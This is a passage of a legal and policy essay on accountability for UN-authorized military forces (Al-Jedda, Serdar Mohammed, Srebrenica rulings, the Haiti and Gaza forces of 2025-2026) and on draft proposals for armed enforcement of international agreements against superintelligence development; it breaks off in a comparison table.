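Hilal Al-Jedda, the claimant in the European Court of Human Rights case *Al-Jedda v. the United Kingdom* (2011), was an Iraqi-born British citizen. US soldiers arrested him at his sister's house in Baghdad in October 2004, apparently on information from British intelligence, and he was then flown to a British detention center in Basra. British officers believed he had recruited terrorists and helped an explosives expert enter Iraq. They held him for more than three years without charge and never showed him the intelligence against him.

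The British government told the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, that the detention was the UN's act. The Council had authorized the multinational force in Iraq in October 2003 and reaffirmed its mandate in Resolution 1546 of June 2004, four months before the arrest. In December 2007 the Lords rejected this argument by four to one. Lord Bingham pointed out that the United States and Britain had invaded and occupied Iraq without a UN mandate, and that the UN had never accepted responsibility for their troops. The coalition reported to the Council, but he considered it "one thing to receive reports, another to exercise effective command and control". Lord Brown found the phrase "ultimate authority and control" "somewhat elusive".

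Lord Rodger dissented because he saw no relevant legal difference between the authorizations for Kosovo and Iraq. He thought it irrelevant that the troops had reached Iraq before the Council approved their presence. His comparison was hard to rebut for anyone who accepted the Kosovo ruling, because the Council arguably had more control in Iraq than in Kosovo. The Iraq mandate listed the force's tasks more precisely, required quarterly reports and provided for review and expiry. But the comparison is a better reason to doubt the Kosovo ruling than to hold the UN responsible for detention in a British prison.

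Al-Jedda still lost in the House of Lords on another point. Under Article 103 of the Charter, a state's Charter duties prevail over its duties under other treaties. The Lords held that the Council's authorization to intern people overrode the right to liberty as far as internment required. They reasoned that an authorization had to have the same priority as an order, because the Council has no troops of its own and can only authorize military action.

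The Strasbourg court reversed that result in July 2011. It found that the Council had neither effective control nor ultimate authority and control over the troops in Iraq. The United States and Britain had set up the command during the invasion, and the Council's resolutions had not changed it. British officers had decided to hold Al-Jedda in a prison that only British forces controlled. UN officials had repeatedly protested against the coalition's use of internment, which made it hard to attribute the practice to the UN.

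The judges also rejected the argument from Article 103, because the Council had permitted Britain to help keep order in Iraq but had not required it to intern anyone without trial. The judges presumed that the Council does not intend to make states violate human rights unless it says so clearly. A government that chooses to use an authorization therefore cannot easily claim that the UN left it no choice. The court awarded Al-Jedda 25,000 euros in damages.

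Britain lost under both tests, so the judges did not choose between them or overrule the Kosovo decision. Messineo finds how they distinguished the two cases problematic, and asks whether they had in fact overruled the earlier one.

### Serdar Mohammed and the immunity claim

British troops captured Serdar Mohammed in Helmand, Afghanistan, on 7 April 2010. The British government said he was a Taliban commander, while he said he was a farmer. The troops belonged to the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), which the Council had authorized and NATO commanded. ISAF's policy was to release prisoners or transfer them to the Afghan authorities within 96 hours, unless its commander approved an extension. Britain held Mohammed until 25 July, partly to question him and partly because the Afghan prison was full.

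In *Serdar Mohammed & Others v Secretary of State for Defence* (2015), the Court of Appeal accepted that the Security Council had enough control over ISAF for ISAF's own acts to count as the UN's. But it attributed Mohammed's detention to Britain, because British ministers and officials had approved it under a British policy without asking ISAF's commander. When ISAF's chief of staff objected to an extended detention in an earlier case in 2006, British officials replied that such decisions were legally theirs. Britain told NATO when it changed its detention policy in 2009, but did not ask for permission. The court did not take the lack of further protest as consent.

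The British government also claimed the UN's immunity from lawsuits. When the judges asked, they learned that nobody had told the Secretary-General. Britain then wrote to him, and the UN's chief lawyer, Miguel de Serpa Soares, replied that operations authorized by the Council but controlled by states or regional organizations were "distinct and separate from the United Nations". The 1946 convention protected peacekeepers but not ISAF. The Court of Appeal called the government's claim "misconceived".

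If ISAF's commander had ordered the detention himself, the English judges would probably have attributed it to the UN, even though the UN's lawyer had told them that ISAF was separate from the UN. A prisoner held by the multinational command could therefore have been worse off than one held by the British army.

In *Al-Waheed v Ministry of Defence* (2017), the UK Supreme Court heard Mohammed's case together with one from Iraq. Attribution was no longer an issue, and the remaining dispute was over what the Council had authorized. The court held by seven votes to two that British forces could detain people for longer than 96 hours if imperative reasons of security made it necessary. Most of the judges found this power in the phrase "all necessary measures", even though the Council's resolutions on Afghanistan did not mention detention. But a majority also found that Britain had violated Mohammed's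 right to challenge his detention, because the reviews were not independent and he could not take part in them.

In the lead judgment, Lord Sumption described the troops in the Kosovo cases as operating "under direct United Nations command". The European Court of Human Rights had said the command was delegated and "not direct". Even Britain's highest court could therefore describe an authorized force as if it were a UN force.

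The claimants gained less than the ruling on attribution had suggested they would. The breach did not guarantee Mohammed damages, because a fair review might have kept him in custody anyway. On the same day, the court unanimously allowed the government to rely on "Crown act of state" (UKSC Blog, *Rahmatullah (No 2) v MoD & Anor; Mohammed & Ors v MoD*, 2017). This doctrine protects the government from ordinary damages claims over inherently governmental acts in military operations abroad. Claims under human rights law remained possible, but in 2021 Parliament generally barred those brought more than six years after the events.

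### The Dutch judges and troops under UN command

The Dutch soldiers at Srebrenica were UN peacekeepers under a UN commander, so the Netherlands had a stronger argument than Britain for holding the UN responsible. After Bosnian Serb troops captured the town in July 1995, thousands of people took refuge in and around the Dutch base. Hasan Nuhanović, a UN interpreter, was allowed to stay, but the Dutch battalion made his father and younger brother leave. It also sent away Rizo Mustafić, an electrician who worked for the battalion. Bosnian Serb forces killed all three who were made to leave.

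In September 2013 the Dutch Supreme Court held the state responsible for these three deaths. Applying Article 7, it found that the Netherlands had effective control over the battalion's conduct. By the time of the deaths, the mission to protect the town had failed and the Dutch government was helping to direct the evacuation. The judges added that the same act can be attributable to both a state and the UN, so they did not have to decide whether the UN also had control. They declined to limit their review for fear of discouraging future missions, because doing so would leave courts almost no room to examine peacekeepers' conduct.

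In a later case about some 350 men whom the battalion had sent from the base, the same court limited the state's liability to 10 percent of the damage because it thought the men would have had only a small chance of survival if the Dutch had let them stay.

The Dutch government had to pay even though its soldiers had served under UN command. In Kosovo, KFOR had never served under a UN commander, yet its participants escaped responsibility because the judges attributed the detention to the UN. Shared attribution handles both situations better, because a government cannot escape responsibility merely by showing that someone else was also responsible. It still does not help the victim recover anything from the UN.

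### Korea, the 1991 air war and later bombing

People attacked from the air have had a much weaker claim at the European Court of Human Rights than people held prisoner. The European Convention on Human Rights protects people within a state's "jurisdiction", which the court regards as mainly territorial. Soldiers can bring a person abroad within their state's jurisdiction by detaining them. But in the Banković case of 2001, the court refused to hear a claim by relatives of people killed when NATO bombed Yugoslavia, because the bombing had not brought the victims within the jurisdiction of NATO's members.

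The Strasbourg court could not have helped Koreans. The Convention took effect in September 1953, weeks after the armistice, and has never applied to the United States, which commanded the UN-flagged force. US law also excludes damages claims that arise abroad or from combat in wartime. Those exclusions would have blocked claims by survivors of the 1991 US attack on the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad. Britain and France had joined the Convention by then, but under the Banković ruling, claims by people their aircraft bombed would probably have failed too.

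In 2003, Iraqis who had lost relatives at Amiriyah filed a criminal complaint in Belgium against former President George H. W. Bush, Dick Cheney, Colin Powell and Norman Schwarzkopf. Belgian law then allowed prosecutions for war crimes committed anywhere. The US defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, threatened to withhold money for NATO's new headquarters in Brussels. The Belgian parliament narrowed the law that summer, and the country's highest court ended the case in September.

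Judges have since examined a few air strikes by authorized forces. In 2009 a German colonel in ISAF ordered US aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers near Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing dozens of civilians. Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused damages to the victims' relatives in 2016. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that Germany had a duty to investigate the deaths, but found its investigation adequate. In 2022 a district court in The Hague held the Netherlands liable for bombing a family compound near Chora, Afghanistan, in 2007, because the state had not shown sufficient grounds for treating it as a military target.

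In July 2025 the Strasbourg court widened the protection against bombing in a case that Ukraine and the Netherlands had brought against Russia. It held that the victims of Russia's attacks during the 2022 invasion were within Russia's jurisdiction. The judges relied on Russia's planned attempt to take control of Ukrainian territory, so the ruling might help victims if European states invaded a country. It would be harder to apply to an air campaign like the one over Libya, where the Council had forbidden an occupation. The case involved no Council authorization, so the court did not have to reconsider attribution to the UN.

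### Which coalition members the courts can reach

People in British custody gained the most from these rulings. Britain can no longer defeat their claims simply by showing that the Council authorized the operation. Prisoners of another European army can rely on the same principle if that army decided to hold them. Prisoners of a multinational commander have a weaker case, and most victims of air strikes still have no reliable way to get compensation.

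The Strasbourg court binds only two of the five permanent members, Britain and France. Russia left the Convention system in 2022, and China and the United States never belonged to it. The court therefore has more influence over the junior partners in an American-led coalition than over the lead state.

In Munaf v. Geren in 2008, the US government argued that federal courts could not hear petitions from two American citizens because the multinational force in Iraq was holding them. As the European Court of Human Rights recounts, the US Supreme Court disagreed because the men's guards answered only to an American chain of command. The Supreme Court still refused to stop the army from handing the men to Iraq for prosecution, despite their fear of torture. The ruling gave little help to foreigners. In 2010 a federal appeals court refused to hear the cases of three foreign men whom the United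 States had captured outside Afghanistan and was holding at its base in Bagram.

British soldiers captured Yunus Rahmatullah, a Pakistani, in Iraq in 2004 and handed him to US forces, who moved him to Bagram. English judges ordered the British government to seek his return. The government asked the United States, which declined, and in 2012 the UK Supreme Court accepted that Britain could do no more. US forces held him until 2014.

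## Haiti and Gaza, 2023 to 2026: forces governed by boards outside the UN

The US government ran the wars in Korea and Kuwait itself, and NATO ran the one in Libya. In the autumn of 2025 the Security Council authorized two forces that are run differently, one to fight gangs in Haiti and one to stabilize Gaza after a ceasefire. Bodies outside the UN direct both forces: a group of seven states for Haiti, and a board chaired by the US president, Donald Trump, for Gaza. The United States belongs to both bodies. It also wrote the Gaza resolution and, with Panama, the Haiti one, according to Security Council Report's *Haiti* (2025).

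Trygve Lie's proposed committee for Korea would have let the UN help supervise the force there. The boards for Haiti and Gaza supervise their forces independently, and the Security Council asks for reports.

### Haiti under Kenyan leadership

Gunmen murdered Haiti's president, Jovenel Moïse, in July 2021, and gangs took over much of the capital, Port-au-Prince. In October 2022 the government asked for foreign troops. Neither the United States nor Canada wanted to lead them, and no country agreed to until Kenya did in the summer of 2023. On 2 October 2023 the Council adopted Resolution 2699 by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. It authorized a Multinational Security Support mission for one year to help the Haitian police fight gangs and guard vital sites. Donors were to pay for it, partly through a UN trust fund.

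The mission never reached half its planned strength of 2,500. At the vote on its successor, the US representative called the new force "five times the size of its predecessor", which implies that the old one had about 1,100 people. Gangs had taken advantage of the long wait for the mission to arrive. The Miami Herald, citing the International Crisis Group, reports that the strongest gangs formed an alliance, Viv Ansanm, soon after Kenya offered to lead the mission. They attacked across the capital just as Kenya and Haiti were completing their agreement in Nairobi in early 2024.

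In February 2025 Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council that the mission could not keep up with the gangs. He recommended more troops, heavier weapons and a UN office to supply the mission.

### A group of seven states

On 30 September 2025 the Council voted 12 to 0, with China, Pakistan and Russia abstaining, to turn the mission in Haiti into the Gang Suppression Force for an initial twelve months. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2793 (2025)* authorized "all necessary measures" and capped the force at 5,500 soldiers and police and 50 civilians. The force may operate without the Haitian police, and its first task is to "neutralize, isolate, and deter" gangs. Denmark's representative pointed out that the Council rarely uses the word "neutralize", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes Transition of Multinational Security Support Mission in Haiti* (2025).

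The governing group, which calls itself the Standing Group of Partners, consists of the Bahamas, Canada, El Salvador, Guatemala, Jamaica, Kenya and the United States. The Council "welcomes" the group's role in giving the force "strategic direction, oversight, and relevant political decision-making", in consultation with Haiti's government. The UN Charter had assigned "strategic direction" to the Military Staff Committee, which would have worked under the Council.

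The Standing Group selects the force commander, who runs daily operations, and a Special Representative, who handles political matters. The Special Representative writes the rules on when troops may shoot, after consulting the commander and the Haitian government. The Council did not reserve a vote on either appointment and only "notes" that the group intends to make them.

The Council asked for more information than it had requested over Kuwait. It wanted quarterly reports, regular updates from the Secretary-General and, within nine months, a strategy with target dates for its objectives "towards an end-state". The force must also tell the Council about any emergency measures it takes to keep order, such as arrests.

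### UN supplies without UN command

The UN's main contribution is a Support Office in Haiti, which provides food, fuel, water, bases, medical care and transport, and reimburses governments for the equipment they bring, including weapons. All UN members share the cost of the office, but the troops' pay still depends on donors. The Miami Herald reports that by late 2025 governments had pledged $151.3 million to the trust fund and paid in $113.2 million. China's representative complained that the United States was demanding "burden-sharing" from others while owing $800 million in peacekeeping dues.

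Supplying a force could give the UN some influence over it. Resolution 2793 makes all support subject to a UN policy that forbids help to security forces when there is a real risk that they will commit grave abuses and their commanders do nothing to prevent it. In principle, the office could cut off an abusive unit's fuel. But *What now for Security Council resolution 2719?*, an essay on UN backing for African Union forces, argues that UN support offices put serving their clients ahead of using supplies to strengthen the UN's political efforts.

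The Council also asked participating states to investigate abuses, provide safe ways to complain and send home units when there was credible evidence of misconduct. It called for proper wastewater treatment as well. UN peacekeepers had brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, starting an epidemic that killed about 10,000 people. The victims' lawsuit in the United States failed because the UN had immunity.

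In July 2026 the new force signed an agreement with Haiti's government that confirmed the force's legal personality and gave its staff certain protections, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council extends mandate of Haiti Gang Suppression Force* (2026). Legal personality normally allows an organization to sign contracts and own property. It also means that a court applying the attribution tests could consider whether the force itself is responsible, besides the UN and the troops' own governments. A Haitian with a claim against the force might then have to overcome the force's immunity instead of the UN's.

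### More soldiers outside the mandate than inside it

Deployment was slow. In January 2026, four months after the vote, it still had no timetable, according to WTOP's *UN criticizes Haiti for lack of progress on a political transition* (2026). The UN Panel of Experts on Haiti's *Interim report* (2026), which covers the period up to February, credits Haitian operations, helped by private contractors, with slowing the gangs' expansion in the capital. The panel was still waiting for more of the authorized force to arrive.

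The Council renewed the mandate on 29 September 2026 in Resolution 2829, this time for only six months, until 31 March 2027. The vote was again 12 to none, with China, Pakistan and Russia abstaining. EFE's *La ONU renueva seis meses el mandato de la fuerza* (2026) reports that the force was still struggling to complete its deployment. A month later, the US embassy publicized an airlift of 600 tons of equipment for the force, whose troop numbers were far below the plan, according to The Rio Times' *Haiti Anti-Gang Force Gets 600-Ton Airlift* (2026).

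El Salvador then sent a large force of its own to Haiti. On the day of the renewal, its legislature had passed a law that approved participation in the authorized force and kept Salvadoran personnel under Salvadoran jurisdiction. On 18 October four Salvadoran military personnel disappeared in a gang attack, and President Nayib Bukele began flying in reinforcements. EconoTimes' *U.N. Says About 200 Salvadoran Personnel in Haiti Fall Under GSF Mandate* (2026) cites an Associated Press count of at least 2,500 Salvadorans in Haiti by early November. A UN spokesperson said that only about 200 of them were under the Council's mandate and UN monitoring.

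El Salvador, one of the seven states that direct the force, had put more than ten times as many troops in Haiti outside the force as inside it. This was probably lawful if Haiti's government consented, since a government may invite foreign troops without asking the Council. But the Council has set no end date for those troops, and no one has to report to it on them. A lobbyist for El Salvador said the two governments had signed an agreement, though he was not sure what kind. Amnesty International USA's *Haiti* (2026) called on both leaders to ensure that the troops respect human rights.

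Private contractors are also fighting the gangs. According to a Haitian Times article reposted by Carroll (2026) in *Bullets Flying in every Direction in Haiti*, there are about 200 of them, in a task force that reports to the prime minister's office and is led by the company of American businessman Erik Prince. Few Haitians who meet an armed foreigner in Port-au-Prince can know which rules apply to him.

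### Gaza: what Resolution 2803 allows

Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and the war that followed killed nearly 70,000 people in Gaza. A ceasefire took effect on 10 October 2025 under a 20-point plan by President Trump. On 17 November the Council adopted a resolution that endorsed the plan and had its text attached. The vote was 13 to none, with China and Russia abstaining.

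The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2803 (2025)* "welcomes" a Board of Peace as a transitional administration for Gaza, with legal personality. The Board is to oversee reconstruction, aid and a committee of Palestinian experts who run daily services, until the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, has completed reforms and can take over. The resolution does not list the Board's members or explain how it makes decisions. The attached plan names only Trump, as chairman, and the former British prime minister Tony Blair.

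Paragraph 7 contains the military authorization. States working with the Board, and the Board itself, may set up a temporary International Stabilization Force under a "unified command acceptable to the BoP". The force may use "all necessary measures", must follow the Board's "strategic guidance" and depends on voluntary funding. Its tasks are:

- to help secure the border areas
- to ensure the demilitarization of Gaza, including the permanent removal of armed groups' weapons
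- to protect civilians and aid operations
- to train and support a new Palestinian police force
- to coordinate safe routes for aid
- to take on "such additional tasks as may be necessary" for Trump's plan

The last item can be read almost as broadly as restoring peace "in the area", the phrase that caused much trouble in Korea and Iraq. The plan it refers to is at least written down, but the Board interprets it.

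The force must also work "in close consultation and cooperation" with Egypt and Israel. Israeli troops are to withdraw in stages linked to demilitarization. The Israeli army, the stabilization force, the plan's guarantors and the United States would agree on the stages, and the resolution gives neither the Council nor the Palestinians a part in that decision. *UN Security Council Resolution 2803 and the Comprehensive Plan*, from the Israeli think tank JCFA, counts the link between withdrawal and demilitarization among the resolution's essential safeguards for Israel and describes the whole design as a "hybrid, non-UN governance and security system".

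The Board's authority and the force's both end on 31 December 2027 unless the Council acts. The Council "requests" a written report from the Board every six months. In Haiti the Secretary-General also has to report on the force, but in Gaza the only report the Council asked for comes from the body that directs the operation. Getting that reporting clause took some bargaining. Pakistan had suggested it, and its ambassador thanked the United States for including it.

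The resolution does not mention Chapter VII. Sierra Leone had proposed a clearer reference and did not get it, so its representative said for the record that the Council was acting under that chapter "in substance". The resolution's use of the phrase "all necessary measures" supports his interpretation.

### Why thirteen members voted for it

The best argument for the resolution was that no other force was available. UN peacekeepers would have needed Israel's cooperation to enter Gaza, and the UN was short of money for its existing missions. The US ambassador, Mike Waltz, said that likely troop contributors, including Indonesia and Azerbaijan, needed a resolution before they could send anyone. He told the Council that a vote against the draft was "a vote to return to war".

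Arab support influenced the doubters more than Waltz's speech did. Eight Arab and Muslim governments had backed the plan, and the Palestinian Authority had welcomed the resolution. Algeria, the Arab Council member that had negotiated for the others, voted in favor, as did Pakistan and Somalia, though all three wanted a firmer commitment to a Palestinian state or a larger Palestinian role.

Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, called the resolution "yet another pig in a poke". According to the record of the UN Security Council's *10046th meeting* (2025), he said that Russia had sought tools of "accountability and control" for the Council from the start of negotiations and that the text left them out. He compared the arrangement to Britain's rule over Palestine under the League of Nations. He also warned that a force with orders to disarm Hamas might become a party to the conflict. As far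 as Russia understood, he said, no potential troop contributor had agreed to that task.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, objected that the United States had given the Council less than two weeks to consider the resolution and had not answered repeated questions about the Board's structure, membership and powers. He saw no means of oversight beyond the written reports. Denmark voted yes but also wanted more clarity about the Board and the force.

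Neither Russia nor China used its veto, and both cited the wishes of the Palestinians and the region. Russia had prepared a rival draft but did not submit it. Their decision not to veto fits Voeten's bargaining model, since a veto might have led to renewed war and would not have produced a UN force. Letting the resolution pass also left them free to blame Washington if the plan failed, and Nebenzia told the other members that they "cannot say that we did not warn them".

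Sierra Leone made the most careful legal argument, although it too voted in favor. It said that the Palestinians' right to self-determination is one of the few rules that even the Council may not override, so the resolution could not make that right depend on the Palestinian Authority's reforms. It also insisted that the Board and the force remain subject to the law of occupation, and that whoever effectively controls territory or people is responsible for them. Francesca Albanese, the UN's independent expert on the Palestinian territories, went further and said that the resolution violated the right to self-determination.

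Sierra Leone's reading of the unclear text is sensible, but it does not bind the Board. The necessity argument justifies a force from outside the UN, and probably US leadership of it, but it does not explain why the Council had to approve a governing board without seeing its rules. Slovenia asked for the Board's terms of reference once they existed, but by then the Council had already voted.

### A year without deployment

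Trump presented the Board of Peace at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Its charter does not limit its role to Gaza, and some governments feared that he meant it to rival the UN (AFP, 2026). The Council had authorized the Board to work only in Gaza.

The plan stalled in Gaza soon after the ceasefire. Hamas did not disarm, Israel did not complete its withdrawal, and the stabilization force did not enter. In July Hamas accepted a 15-point roadmap to give up its weapons and hand over the government, according to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). By the end of November, Gaza's health authorities had counted 1,679 Palestinians killed since the ceasefire, and about 1.36 million people were living in tents and makeshift shelters.

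The Board had begun to press Israel publicly. Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and a senior Board official, warned in a magazine interview that the country was on course to become a pariah. On 29 November Israel's caretaker government approved an "initial pilot" of the force, "with one mission: disarming Hamas". The mission was narrower than the UN mandate, according to Reuters' *Israel approves limited International Stabilization Force mission to enter Gaza* (2026), and left out protecting civilians, training police and securing the borders. The announcement also did not specify when troops would arrive, according to Malvisi's *Who will really govern Gaza as Israel clears limited multinational force?* (2026).

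On 3 December, four days after the approval, the force's American commander, General Jasper Jeffers, said that up to 500 personnel would deploy within 60 days, starting in Rafah, a largely destroyed city on the Egyptian border that the Israeli army controls. Jeffers said the mission was to "establish security and control and facilitate demilitarization", which is broader than the mission the Israeli government described (Cornwell 2026, *US-backed peacekeeping force to enter Gaza within 60 days, commander says*).

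Israel supplied no troops to the force and had no vote in the Council, yet it had more say over what the force would do than any Council member except the United States. Its army controls the ground, and the Council had told the force to cooperate with Israel. A smaller mission is lawful, because an authorization does not oblige anyone to carry out every task. But if foreign soldiers only disarm Hamas in an area under Israeli control, many Palestinians will see them as auxiliaries of the Israeli army. That would make the force more likely to become a party to the conflict, as Nebenzia warned.

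If Jeffers keeps to his schedule, the first troops will arrive by the start of February 2027, when more than half of the authorized period will have passed and eleven months will remain.

### Compared with Resolution 678

| | Iraq: Resolution 678 | Haiti: Resolutions 2793 and 2829 | Gaza: Resolution 2803 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political direction | Not specified; mainly the US government | Standing Group of seven states | Board of Peace, chaired by the US president |
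| Command | Not specified; US and Saudi generals | A commander selected by the Standing Group | A command acceptable to the Board; a US general |
| Money | Participating states and donors | Donors for pay; the UN for logistics | Donors |
| Reports to the Council | "Regularly", with no schedule | Quarterly from the force, plus the Secretary-General's reports | Every six months from the Board |
| End date | None | 31 March 2027 | 31 December 2027 |
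| Troops | About 540,000 from the United States alone | Far below the ceiling of 5,500 in late October 2026 | None in Gaza by 5 December 2026; up to 500 planned |

The end dates are the clearest improvement over Resolution 678, which had none and which the United States could still cite twelve years after the war over Kuwait. The authorization in Resolution 2803 expires at the end of 2027, and Russia or China could veto a renewal. The Board of Peace could outlast the authorization because the Council welcomed the Board but did not create it. The United States can also veto any attempt to end the authorization early.

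Control has improved less since 1990, when the Council did not say who would direct the war. In 2025 it said which boards would direct the two forces, but it kept no part in choosing the boards' members. Haiti's Standing Group at least has seven known members, and the United States has to work with the other six. The Gaza resolution does not state any way for the Board's members to overrule its chairman.

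The Security Council gets better reporting on Haiti than it did on the war over Kuwait. Reports on Gaza follow a firmer schedule, but the board that writes them is hardly neutral, since it is describing its own administration. Few outsiders can enter the territory, so the Council has less independent evidence than it had about the coalition's actions during the war over Kuwait.

### Too little force

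The forces authorized for Haiti and Gaza have so far done much less than the Council intended, whereas critics after Resolution 678 worried that a powerful coalition would do more. Money is part of the reason. Other governments covered most of the extra US costs in the war over Kuwait, while donors paid the Haitian trust fund about $113 million. The United States also had urgent reasons of its own to fight Iraq. In Haiti and Gaza it has been willing to direct the operations and fly in equipment, but it has looked mostly to other countries for soldiers.

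Deploying a force late or with too few troops does harm of its own. The Crisis Group feared that Haiti's gangs would respond to the announcement of a second force as they had to the first, by attacking before it arrived. In September 2026, the Council had to renew the year-old Gang Suppression Force, which had not yet had enough troops to show whether it could work. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect judges the whole international response in Haiti insufficient for the scale of the crisis.

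Where an authorized force is absent, others operate in its place. These include private contractors and Salvadoran troops outside the mandate in Haiti, and the Israeli army and Hamas in Gaza. The reporting requirements, conduct rules and end dates that Council members negotiated do not apply to any of them.

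## Armed enforcement of an AI agreement: the proposals and the risk of drift

No government has signed an AI treaty that provides for military force, so only drafts exist. The most detailed draft would put a small board outside the UN in charge, as in Haiti and Gaza. The board would start with two members, the United States and China.

### A treaty draft with a council of two

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants to stop the development of superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its researchers expect that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty against it, article by article.

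The treaty would work mainly by controlling hardware. Training a powerful AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialized chips. The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored facilities. The parties would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer.

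An Executive Council would govern the agreement. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of the United States and China. The two countries would decide by consensus, approve inspections, set and fund the budget, and appoint the head of a technical body whose decisions either could veto. Other parties could suggest amendments, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the Council's members agreed on it. The United States and China could therefore amend the treaty for all the other parties. The five permanent members of the Security Council cannot amend the UN Charter on their own, because amendments need ratification by two-thirds of all UN members.

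Scher and colleagues defend this concentration of power as reflecting "the underlying geopolitical realities". They argue that the two countries lead in AI, that no agreement could work without them, and that a small council can react quickly. They expect other states with significant power might join the council later.

Article XII of the draft covers the use of force, which it calls "protective actions". Any party may act if it has "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is building superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. The target need not be a party to the treaty. The party taking action may sabotage computers, seize chips or attack AI hardware with its armed forces, as long as the action is necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, it should first try other approaches, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, but it does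 not have to wait for the Council's answer.

The acting party must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the action as a pretext for conquest or regime change. Afterward, the Executive Council reviews the action and can call for sanctions if it was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed.

MIRI published an earlier version of *Article XII* online in September 2025. It also allowed any party to strike first and face review later, citing the same right of self-defense. But in that version, an international agency certified that the threat had ended, and the Executive Council reported on its reviews to a conference of all the parties. In the November paper, "the coalition" certifies that the threat has ended, and the Council no longer has to report to the other parties, so smaller states have lost their only formal role in judging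 an attack.

The legal basis for a strike is weak when the target state has not joined the agreement. Article XII relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that self-defense "may require pre-emptive actions". But Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training an AI model is not an armed attack. A treaty cannot take away the rights of a state outside it, and UN members' duties under the Charter prevail over their other treaties. A strike on such a state would need either Security Council authorization or a much wider idea of self-defense than most lawyers accept. The parties could promise each other not to call the strike aggression, but that promise would not bind other states.

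Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the UN sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and US air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Operation Desert Fox against Iraq in 1998. The Security Council imposed the sanctions but authorized none of the attacks. Scher and colleagues use precedents only to show that states can take such actions, not that the actions work. The list should still concern anyone worried about drift, because the United States took part in all three attacks (reportedly, in the case of Stuxnet), and each time the attackers judged the evidence themselves.

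### Punishment, sabotage and restraint

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch, who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic production. Violators would face "condign punishments", and no state could use a veto to protect itself. Once the controls worked, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

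The Baruch Plan did not create a force to carry out the punishments, and only the United States had the bomb. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the weapons first and would not give up its veto. On 30 December the commission approved a report based on the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never put it into effect. The report also suggested that a violation might be grave enough to trigger the right of self-defense under Article 51, a passage MIRI could cite in a legal argument.

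Dean Acheson, then the second-ranking official in the State Department, thought Baruch's fight over the veto was a mistake, because punishing a great power meant war whatever the voting rule. The report he had sponsored earlier that year relied instead on warning. If a great power seized the atomic plants on its territory, the others would know at once and could prepare.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to restrain each other without a treaty. A government that feared a rival would use AI to dominate it, or would lose control of the AI, would sabotage the rival's project. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The measures they describe escalate from spying and covert tampering to open cyberattacks on data centers and power plants, then missile strikes, and finally threats against targets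 unrelated to AI. They think missile strikes are probably unnecessary, but expect states to break any treaty that has no threat of force behind it.

Drift cannot occur in that arrangement, because the attacking state has no mandate from anyone and makes every decision from the start. Hendrycks and colleagues would limit the danger by having governments explain in advance what would provoke them, build data centers far from cities and accept inspections.

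*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) prefers the model of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors report a violation, the violator loses access to the technology, and the case can go to the Security Council. The paper says that under the nuclear treaty "no single state acts alone". The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026 contradict this. The paper acknowledges that the treaty has struggled against determined violators such as North Korea.

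Al Ramiah and colleagues would build much of the enforcement into AI chips, which could shut down when a license lapses or a training run exceeds its limit. If that worked, there would be less reason for airstrikes. It would also give whoever issues the licenses a great deal of power over other countries' computers, and Al Ramiah and colleagues don't specify which international body would issue them.

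*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes requiring audits when training exceeds a set amount of computation and letting a network of government AI safety institutes pause development. It also compares the thresholds in other proposals, which range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Because the highest is ten thousand times the lowest, a government could be a dangerous violator under one proposal while easily complying with another.

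*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that an agreement might not need strong enforcement. It describes two states that can each hold back from superintelligence or race to build it. If both hold back, each gets 10 points. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

Suppose one state thinks that the other will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is worth 10*p* to it on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one-ninth, or about 11 percent. With numbers like these, a state needs only a little confidence that the other will hold back, and imperfect inspections could provide it. Katzke and Futerman think the prospect of war might be "enforcement enough" for the rest.

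The result depends heavily on the score of 2 points. A government that believed it could control a superintelligence and dominate its rivals might give that outcome 12 points, and would then race whatever the other side did. Katzke and Futerman argue that a well-informed government would not believe this, since racing risks war, loss of control and the end of democracy at home. But governments that do believe it are the reason a treaty needs enforcement.

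### A secret training run outside the agreement

Suppose the MIRI treaty is in force. A mid-sized country that never joined has smuggled in 10,000 chips as powerful as the H100 and started a large training run in a hidden data center. US intelligence finds out. The US government could ask the Security Council for a resolution like 678 or use Article XII. Nobody has applied Article XII, so the right-hand column below is an inference from its text.

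| | A resolution like 678 | Article XII |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds the facts? | US intelligence; Council members can question it before they vote | US intelligence; nobody has to check it before the attack |
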